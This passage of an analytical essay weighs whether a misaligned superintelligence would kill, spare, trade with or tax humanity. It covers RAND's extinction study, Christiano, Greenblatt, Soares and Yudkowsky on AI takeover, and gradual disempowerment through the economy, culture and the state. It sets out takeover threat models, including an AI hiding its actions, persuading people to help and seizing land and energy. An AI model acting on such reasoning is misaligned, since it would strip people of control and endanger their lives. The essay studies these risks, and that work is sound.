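Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million times in fifty years, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also warns against assuming that a past growth trend will continue. A model from 1960 fitted past world population growth but implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.

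These are strong reasons to doubt the most extreme forecasts, but weaker reasons to doubt a more modest explosion, since the model above already includes ideas becoming harder to find. Steady gains can also matter a great deal in a contest. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating soon makes the result nearly certain. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

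The extinction argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because AI could also become superintelligent gradually. An explosion would mainly give people less time to notice problems and respond.

### The evidence of 2026

AI's ability to solve problems is no longer in much doubt. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The following month the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. But a setup error had given the model extra access at the start, and the network had no active defenders, so the test measured the model's skill at breaking in much better than its skill at staying in while someone tried to remove it.

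AI also does a fast-growing share of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

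Results on other tests were less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Epoch AI also tried models on 11 tasks from its own work and graded them as it would its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 per cent. The UK AISI's *Technical primer*, published at the end of November, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

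Weaknesses like these may not last. In July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little sign that models learned from repeatedly playing a complex board game. By October, the best models had gone in six months from struggling with a strategy video game to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty, according to a later issue (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Other limits lie outside the AI. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, factories need specialised materials, and regulators have to approve things. These delays would also slow an AI trying to build its own factories or weapons, though less so if it could take over existing factories or persuade their owners to cooperate.

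Preparation also matters. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that works on national security, has run exercises in which participants respond to AI seizing physical systems. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report that the participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis. A government that lacks these might lose to an AI it could otherwise have contained.

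### What killing everyone would take

Killing everyone is a very different task from winning control. *Extinction of the human species* explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

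RAND studied this question in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for ways AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone.

They concluded that even a war using every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but isolated communities would be very hard to reach. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, though deliberate and much more extreme warming might.

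In the team's view, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going once there were no people to support it.

None of the scenarios could happen by accident, and all would be immensely difficult to carry out. But Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to.

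The study is good evidence that some people would survive a clumsy or short-lived attack. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence that has already defeated humanity, because it considered only three familiar threats and assumed that the AI was trying to kill everyone. In MIRI's scenario, machinery spreads until its waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable, which could happen even if the AI were not trying to kill anyone.

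The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that conquerors rarely need to kill many people. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had won control in a similar way could then do anything else as slowly as it liked. Taking control can indeed require few deaths, though the bombing worked because a German army had already invaded. The argument for extinction then depends on whether a victorious AI would want people dead.

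People could also die without any AI intending it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways that processes involving AI could kill all or almost all humans, according to who, if anyone, intended the deaths. The deaths could be unintended, or a state, an institution, an individual or an AI could intend them. In the paper's story about states, governments give fleets of drones automatic rules for retaliation, and small violations escalate into a world war. In the story about unintended deaths, people gradually lose their economic and political power, and machines cover farmland with solar panels.

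The five categories cover every case by definition, so they are useful for checking that nothing is missing. The stories illustrate the categories but don't show that any of them is likely. Killing "almost all" people is also different from extinction, since a drone war could leave a few hundred thousand alive. The classification splits the standard argument about misaligned AI by intent. An AI that starved people by using up their farmland would kill them unintentionally, while one that killed them to stop them from interfering would do so intentionally.

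### Conquerors and other species

Many people find history more persuasive than models. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec Empire had fallen. Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Incas with fewer than 200 men. Both had better weapons, but also a great deal of help. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought for Cortés, smallpox killed many of the defenders, and Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war.

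The conquests of the Aztecs and Incas support the claim that a small group can overpower a much larger society, especially a divided one. An AI might exploit human divisions in the same way. The conquests also count against a simple version of Karnofsky's argument, because the side with far more people lost. They are better evidence about disempowerment than about extinction, since millions of descendants of the Aztecs and Incas are alive today.

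Writers tend to pick conquests that succeeded, and anyone who counted only Cortés and Pizarro would greatly overestimate how often a technological advantage is enough to win. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with much the same equipment as Cortés, and only four of them reached Mexico. The Mapuche of southern Chile held off Spain for more than two centuries.

The comparison with other species covers a larger difference in intelligence. People are weaker than gorillas, yet the survival of gorillas now depends mostly on what people do. People have driven many other species extinct, often by using the land those species lived on. Still, a person alone in a forest has little power over a gorilla. Human dominance came from cooperation and from knowledge that built up over thousands of generations. AI starts with most of the knowledge that people have written down, which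 makes the comparison more worrying. However, people design AI, test it and supply its electricity, while gorillas had no such influence over people.

One way to avoid picking favourable cases is to count every case of some kind. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimates a starting probability from several sets of past events that an AI takeover might resemble, and he encourages readers to adjust it. The estimate depends heavily on which set seems most relevant, because invaders have often conquered their neighbours but no new technology has yet wiped out humanity.

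## Why would it kill people rather than ignore them, keep them or trade with them?

A misaligned superintelligence that ran its own power stations and factories, and that nobody could switch off, might not need people for anything. Cortés, by contrast, wanted tribute and labour, which only living people could supply.

The best-known reason to expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill people is that it could use their atoms. Yudkowsky wrote in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that an AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". This is a weak argument if taken literally, because all human bodies together weigh about 400 billion kilograms, roughly one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's mass, and contain nothing rare. It is stronger as shorthand for the AI using everything people live on, including land,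 air and sunlight.

### Fuel, habitat and rivals

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and describes three ways it could kill them, one of which is burning living things for fuel. He recalls that burning everything alive on a square metre releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day, which is roughly right for land. The Sun offers vastly more energy in the long run, but the AI could use both. Burning the forests could help it build faster at the start, and so reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

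An AI could also kill people by ruining their habitat while doing something else. It might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), blocking the sunlight that keeps the Earth from freezing. In a comment on Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought it more plausible that very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate long before that.

Finally, an AI might kill people because, having built one superintelligence, they might build another with different goals. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier for an AI than watching them forever. A commenter answered that guarding each person with several superintelligences would take few resources compared with feeding that person. This motive is strongest while the AI's hold on power is insecure and weakest once the AI has won.

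### Sparing the Earth a little sunlight

Some people expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky answers them in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The Earth has a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres and is a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres from the Sun. It intercepts this share of the Sun's light:

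π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 million)² / (4 × (150 billion)²) ≈ 4.5 parts in ten billion

An AI would give up at least that much by leaving a hole in its Dyson sphere for the Earth, and the hole would have to follow the Earth around the Sun. A permanent gap along the whole orbit would let out at least 4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light, though collectors that tilted out of the way as the Earth passed could avoid most of that loss.

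Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77, but Arnault won't send $77 to everyone who wants it. Being able to afford the gift doesn't give him a reason to make it. Even if he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion purchases, and there are far more possible purchases than that.

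If the AI did want people to live, their bodies would use very little of the available energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 billion watts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Yudkowsky is right that an indifferent agent won't spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. But he grants that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he felt like it, and billionaires give much larger sums to causes they care about only mildly. If the AI has even a weak reason to keep people alive, it matters a great deal that doing so would take so little.

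### Christiano's answer

Christiano based his reply on that point. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. In his view, the main drawback of sparing people is delay, because the AI would have to keep the Earth habitable while it built. He thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

The part of the universe that a spacecraft could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so a month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion of it out of reach. Burning every plant and animal on Earth would release only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a twentieth of a millisecond.

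With so few resources at stake, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people would willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that created it.

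Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He believed that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *like* humans. But he expected such an AI to replace people with an improved imitation, as nature lovers might redesign an ecosystem to remove its suffering, and he counted that as killing them.

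So the two largely agree about what a fully indifferent AI would do. They disagree about what an AI that cared slightly about people would do, and about how likely full indifference is. The evidence from training is mixed on how likely it is.

### What "caring slightly" could mean

Suppose an AI could have a billion galaxies but must give up one of them to spare humanity. If it values human survival about as much as a single star, it lets people die, because a galaxy contains around a hundred billion stars. If it instead sets aside a millionth of whatever it owns for the people who already exist, it can give up as many as a thousand galaxies for them, so they live. These two kinds of AI might have behaved in exactly the same way while they had few resources.

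Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) drew objections along these lines. One commenter wrote that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1 per cent of it towards apples. Another estimated that an ideal computer using the matter needed to keep one person comfortable could do as many calculations in one second as all of today's computers would in three billion years. An AI that wanted as much computing as possible would care about losing that capacity, however small a fraction of the universe the matter was.

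Greenblatt agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive. He was describing an AI that would still give up a billionth of its resources after learning how much it had. People often have values like this. Even those who mostly want to maximise total happiness would probably not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain another galaxy. His critics replied that such values are peculiar to humans, and one of them thought they would badly handicap a superintelligence.

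Whether the island AI left any farmland also depended on the form its concern took. There is no direct evidence about which form a superintelligence's values would take. Respect for creatures that already exist would protect people better than a liking for humans, since an AI that merely liked having humans around could make new ones to its own taste.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop that last worry in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that an AI picked up millions of preferences in training, including one for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous. Or it might put digital copies of everyone into a simulation, where the first person to master the controls becomes dictator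 until the stars burn out. They offer these examples to show how small the target is, not as predictions.

The examples show how an AI that cares slightly about people could produce a terrible future. They are a weaker argument for extinction, because people or their copies survive in several of them.

### A race between AIs

Christiano still thought there was around a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AI systems, which can make it very hard to spare people.

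Suppose two equally large AIs each double their factories every month and will eventually divide everything in proportion to size. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, it ends up half as big as its rival, and its share falls from a half to a third. By sparing people, it has lost a third of what it would have had. An AI with no rivals would lose only about one part in 60 billion from a month's delay.

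| What the AI would give up to keep people alive | If it has no rivals and is patient | If it is in this race |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | People die | People die |
| Resources worth one star | People die | People die |
| A millionth of its resources | People live | People die |
| Half of its resources | People live | People live |

The two AIs could avoid the loss by agreeing to pause together, so the danger arises only if they fail to make or keep that agreement. Soares doubted there would be long fights over resources, because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

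Impatience, like a rival, can make an AI lose more by waiting. An AI that valued everything 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait would lose about one part in 1,200 from a month's delay, tens of millions of times as much as a patient one. But an impatient AI also has less reason to spend years taking over the world, and more reason to accept a deal from people now.

Christiano also argued that a fairly weak AI might kill many people during the takeover itself, for instance by carrying out threats. Or an AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, or disliking people. He considered each of these more likely than the standard story, in which an AI that doesn't care about people at all kills them for resources.

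### Greenblatt's estimates

In his *Notes*, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AI has already taken over. He estimates an 85 per cent or so chance that it would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because of a race, impatience or neglect. That gives about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive is present and sufficient. After adjusting for AIs that care a good deal more, or that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity.

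| Cause of death, given a takeover | Deaths short of extinction or including it | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large fraction die | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if growth doesn't cause extinction | 5% |
| All causes | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

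"Death" here includes changing people without their consent so much that they would consider it as bad as dying. An AI with only a weak motive to keep people alive could boil the oceans and keep the survivors in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

He has revised his estimates both down and up. In the discussion of Soares's essay, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two in three chance that it would then kill the rest, making extinction about 33 per cent likely. He later lowered the chance that it would kill more than 99 per cent to about 20 per cent. After publishing his *Notes*, he became slightly less optimistic, raising the chance that industrial growth would kill most people to 35 per cent and putting something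 effectively like extinction at around 25 per cent.

He guessed that 60% of his optimism comes from trade and 40% from kindness. The AI would be trading with beings elsewhere rather than with people on Earth. It might one day meet aliens who would pay for humanity's survival, or it might strike bargains with distant beings it could never contact, if each side could predict what the other would do. This hope is fragile because, as another commenter argued, an AI could keep frozen or digital copies of people and sell those instead, which would suit a wider range of buyers. Soares accepts that aliens might buy records of human brains, but he doesn't count that as survival.

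### Trade with people

A more familiar hope rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example in the MIRI essay, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades extra buns for some of Sylvania's hot dogs, they can have the same meals with Freedonia working 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

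The principle is correct, but it assumes that both countries continue to exist. It compares trading with not trading, but not with taking the other country's land. Suppose a worker produces 1 unit of something an AI wants, while the AI could produce 5 units with the land and energy that keep the worker alive.

| What the AI does | What the AI gains |
|---|---|
| Ignores the worker | 0 |
| Buys the worker's unit for 0.5 | 0.5 |
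| Takes the worker's unit and pays nothing | 1 |
| Takes the land and energy | 5 |

The AI gains more by trading with the worker than by ignoring them, as the principle implies, but it gains ten times as much by seizing the land as by trading. It would choose to trade only if seizing the land made it lose more than 4.5 units, for example through resistance or punishment. It would also leave the worker in place if the land were worth less than 0.5 units to it. People would therefore be safest while machines were bad at using the resources people live on.

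The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an all-powerful AI with no concern for people might choose to tax them rather than rob them. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything this year, *s* what it gets each year after that from people who no longer bother to produce much, and *T* a yearly tax that leaves them reason to keep working. The AI counts next year's income at a fraction *δ* of this year's. It prefers to tax if

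*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 10, *s* = 1 and *T* = 4, it taxes if *δ* is at least two-thirds. At *δ* = 0.9, taxing forever is worth 40 and robbery is worth 19. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software can last indefinitely. In his account, the worst outcome happens only if the AI doesn't care about the future and people can neither punish it nor escape to a rival AI.

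But the model also assumes that *T* is larger than *s*, meaning that people are worth more to the AI as taxpayers than after it has robbed them. That assumption fails in the example of the worker, where seizing the land gives the AI 5 units every year and no tax can raise more than 1. A patient AI then has even more reason to seize the land than an impatient one. Thompson expects people to stay useful because a superintelligence would have better things to do than mine zinc. But it could build simple machines to mine zinc, and would choose them over people if they needed less land and energy for the same work.

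### Would AIs respect property?

Enforced rights could protect the worker, who might then rent the land to the AI for 3 units and live on the income. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Repeated small trades would then be worth more to both sides than a fight. The writer Guive Assadi said in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *48*) that their proposal relies on AIs still wanting to employ people, for instance to maintain data centres.

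In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that property rights could protect people even after their labour became worthless. Assadi treats secure property as a convention that everybody follows because everybody else does, so AIs that took what people owned would weaken the convention that protects AIs from one another.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently often ignored the property of people from other cultures. European powers honoured contracts among themselves while they seized land elsewhere. Assadi's argument is strongest if many AIs depend on existing human law and can't easily agree on a new rule that leaves people out. It doesn't apply to a single AI that already controls everything.

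### Ants, cows and horses

Sceptics about trade with AI often point out that people don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Katja Grace, 2023) argues that this is because we can't talk to ants, not because they have nothing to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks or leave our kitchens when asked, and we can't get most of this work by force. A colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, and Grace guesses that it could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5. An AI could talk to us, so that barrier to trade wouldn't exist.

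Grace acknowledges that ants can do many things people can't, whereas an AI might eventually do everything people can. The comparison also leaves out living space. Builders destroy ants' nests without a thought, but about 20 quadrillion ants are still alive, mainly because people haven't covered the whole planet with buildings. An AI that used the entire surface of the Earth, or all of the Sun's light, would leave people nowhere to survive.

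Cows and horses have been directly useful to people. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them. Soares expects the number of cows to fall in the same way if laboratories learn to make good meat without them. Cows also show that being useful doesn't guarantee good treatment. Neither species is extinct, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. This is the kind of slight care that Christiano and Soares disagree about.

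### Specimens and spares

An AI might keep people to study them, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that a superintelligence may not have anything like curiosity, and that if it did, it could probably design minds that interested it more. They add that an AI that valued history could store a description of every brain and let the people die. This follows from their more general claim in *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. The claim is persuasive for ordinary work, but weaker for an AI that wanted to know how the actual species that created it would develop. Such an AI would still need only a small population.

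Others suggest that an AI could keep people as insurance. The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody imagines them as caretakers who would repair an AI's machines if a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse disabled all the machines at once. Kanad Chakrabarti's *epistle to the successor* (2025) argues that an AI unsure of what it might need later could find it easier to preserve humanity than to destroy it and have to recreate it. He hopes that future AIs will be trained on the essay.

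Keeping people as insurance makes most sense early on, when all the AI's equipment is on one planet. Later, shielded machines or copies near other stars would be better insurance. A few thousand human caretakers would probably be enough, so an AI with this motive could spare humanity from extinction and still kill nearly everyone.

### How far indifference leads to death

An AI that didn't care about people at all, wanted as much as it could get and had secure control of the Earth would almost certainly kill everyone eventually. It would have no reason to stop building factories or solar collectors when they made the Earth uninhabitable, so people could die without it ever deciding to kill them. An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if its goal were modest, if they were worth more to it than the resources they use, or if someone else offered it something in return.

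A small amount of concern for people can change that result if it leads the AI to give up a fixed share of its resources, and if the AI is secure and patient. The same concern does little for people during a violent takeover or a race between AIs, and it wouldn't give them back control of their future. Yudkowsky and Soares still consider it overwhelmingly likely that everyone would die. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say they don't mean their book's title as a claim of certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

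Christiano considers the risk unacceptable whether the chance of billions of deaths is 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about that chance should change what anyone does. A commenter on Soares's essay replied that the difference still matters to the public, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who owns distant galaxies.

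## Could institutions stop serving people without any AI rebelling?

Christiano and Greenblatt tried to estimate deaths following an AI takeover, but people could also lose control of their future while every AI system did roughly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies, governments and cultures might slowly stop serving people as machines took over the work people do for these institutions. *Gradual disempowerment* is this loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden seizure of power.

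They start from the fact that these institutions serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer them without trying, because institutions need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

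Being needed gives people influence only if they can also refuse to work. Enslaved people grew most of the cotton in the American South but had no say in how planters or legislatures treated them. Free workers have influence because they can stop working and are expensive to replace. AI could make them cheap to replace, even where the law still protects their right to strike.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, a share that has barely changed in over a century. People earn wages and spend them on what they want, which gives companies a reason to produce it. A commuter can buy coffee because the commuter earns a living, and because farmers, shippers and baristas earn theirs by supplying it.

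Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work, there would be few tasks left to move to, and most of the money that now goes to workers would go elsewhere. This could happen even if companies didn't want it, because one that insisted on human approval for every decision could lose business to a rival whose AI decided in seconds. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few such obligations for AI. Students might stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would leave companies more dependent on machines.

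In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow early in automation, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. If the model is right, a decade of rising wages would be weak evidence that workers will do well in the next decade.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today, but they control a shrinking share of an economy that mostly serves AI systems. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet even basic needs.

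### Culture

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruins a community tends to disappear along with the community. This has limited how harmful an ideology could become and still survive. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated ideas among themselves, an ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed it.

An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material ended up in the training data of later models. People could then get other companies' models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of text, and the pattern spread partly because models could reproduce it so easily.

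AI also offers patience and affection that many people can't easily get from one another, so people may choose AI companions, advisers and teachers without anybody pushing them to. Kulveit and colleagues compare one possible result with the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors did, but their peoples' cultures have little influence over the countries those peoples live in.

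This part of the argument has less evidence than the part about the economy. People already spend much of their time with media they didn't help make, and they still argue about it and turn against it.

### The state, and a strike

Governments need money, soldiers and officials. Even a dictatorship has a reason to pay for schools if it needs skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government that treats their families badly may have nobody willing to defend it.

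Suppose a country raises 100 units of revenue a year, 70 of them from taxes on wages. Its workers call a general strike and demand reforms that would cost 10 units. Decades later, AI does most of the work. The government now raises 300 units, only 5 of them from taxes on wages, and the remaining workers strike for the same reforms.

| | Before AI does most of the work | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | 100 | 300 |
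| Revenue from wages | 70 | 5 |
| Lost in a three-month strike | 17.5 | 1.25 |
| Share of yearly revenue lost | 17.5% | 0.4% |
| Cost of the reforms | 10 | 10 |

The first government loses less by giving in than by waiting out the strike, but the second loses eight times as much by giving in as by waiting. The second government is three times as rich and could pay for the reforms with about 3 per cent of its revenue, but, like Arnault with his $77, it has no financial reason to.

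Elected governments need votes as well as revenue, so they rarely dare to cut pensions, even though pensioners earn no wages and can't strike. The second government is dangerous mainly if elections have also stopped working, which Kulveit and colleagues fear could happen. Ministers could rely on AI to draft laws too complicated for voters to follow, and AI surveillance could stop protests before they began. A president who ignored an election result would normally need soldiers willing to go along, but machines could replace them.

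### What oil states suggest

Some governments, known as *rentier states*, already depend very little on their citizens' work because they live on income from oil or other natural resources. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for how rich they were. One explanation is that oil income lets rulers buy people's support and pay for a large police force without needing to tax them.

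Other researchers dispute this. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some of them back to 1800, and found that growing dependence on resources had not generally made them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies and began keeping the profits.

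Existing institutions also seem to matter. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered its first large oil field in 1969, and it still is. This is encouraging, since many countries will enter an age of advanced AI as democracies. But oil only brings in money, so Norway still needs people to work as police officers, nurses, judges and engineers. AI could eventually bring in money and do those jobs too.

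Rentier states also show that people can lose political influence and still live comfortably. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar get free health care and pay no income tax, though they can't vote their rulers out. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made the ruling family very rich while most people stayed poor. When citizens can put so little pressure on their rulers, how they live depends heavily on what those rulers want.

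### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can spend again, but they now depend on the government for nearly everything, and it no longer needs them for revenue. If the next government cuts the payments, people can't threaten to withhold their work or taxes.

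Protecting culture can have a similar drawback, because a government that regulates AI propaganda gains more control over what people hear. If a country instead gives voters more direct power over the government, whoever shapes public opinion gains power too. Companies can also turn money into political and cultural influence, as tobacco companies did for decades by lobbying governments and advertising to the public.

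Citizens could own shares in AI companies, which would give them an income that didn't depend on wages or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's warning that ownership may not preserve power when an economy changes quickly. English landowners were powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost much of that power to industrialists. Many of their families stayed rich for generations, so the example gives more reason to expect shareholders to survive than to keep their influence.

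### Would it end in extinction?

Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly that people could permanently lose control of their future, and say much less about extinction. But they think a permanent, worldwide loss of influence "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because people need a lot of land, energy and other resources to live well.

The step from lost influence to extinction needs several further premises:

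- Machines can run and expand the economy without people.
- The automated economy competes for the land, water and energy that people live on.
- Nobody who still has power protects them.
- This happens everywhere, including to people who grow their own food.

People can starve in a rich economy if they have too little to offer in exchange for food. Suppose a family earns 100 units and spends 20 on food. The economy booms and the family's income doubles to 200, but AI companies' demand for farmland for solar panels and data centres makes food ten times as expensive. The family now has to spend its entire income on the same food, and if the price rises any further, they will go hungry. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, about a million people died while farms went on exporting cattle and butter to people who could pay for them.

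The premise about protection is the hardest to support if AI systems still obey their owners. Like the executives who sold leaded petrol, the owners would be human and would need a habitable planet. They might let other people starve, but some people would survive. For everybody to die, the owners would have to lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues mention ways this could happen. Some AI systems might in effect own themselves. Automated companies might come to trade mostly with one another, in what the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell call a "production web". Eventually, none of these companies might have any commercial reason to keep people alive. Pollution or a war between automated armies could then kill people without anybody having chosen it.

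Gradual disempowerment leads much more directly to people losing influence than to their extinction. But it could make people easier to kill, because they might have no way to object by the time something threatened their lives.

### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026 the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticised this kind of scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event makes it collapse. In his view, both treat technology as the driving force and society as passive. Both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

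Jedlička has historical reasons to expect opposition. People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can change what happens. If customers believe that a healthy bank will fail, they withdraw their money, which may make it fail. Similarly, many people who expect AI to take their jobs might organise, strike or elect politicians who restrict it long before it can do those jobs. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI. Countries might also take different paths, and some people might turn against AI while others grow attached to it.

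Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they do discuss opposition. They ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, and their proposals include taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight and strengthening democracy. But they argue that opposition becomes harder as people lose leverage. Strikes are powerful while employers need workers, and boycotts while companies need customers. They also argue that a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't, so opposition would have to succeed in many countries at once.

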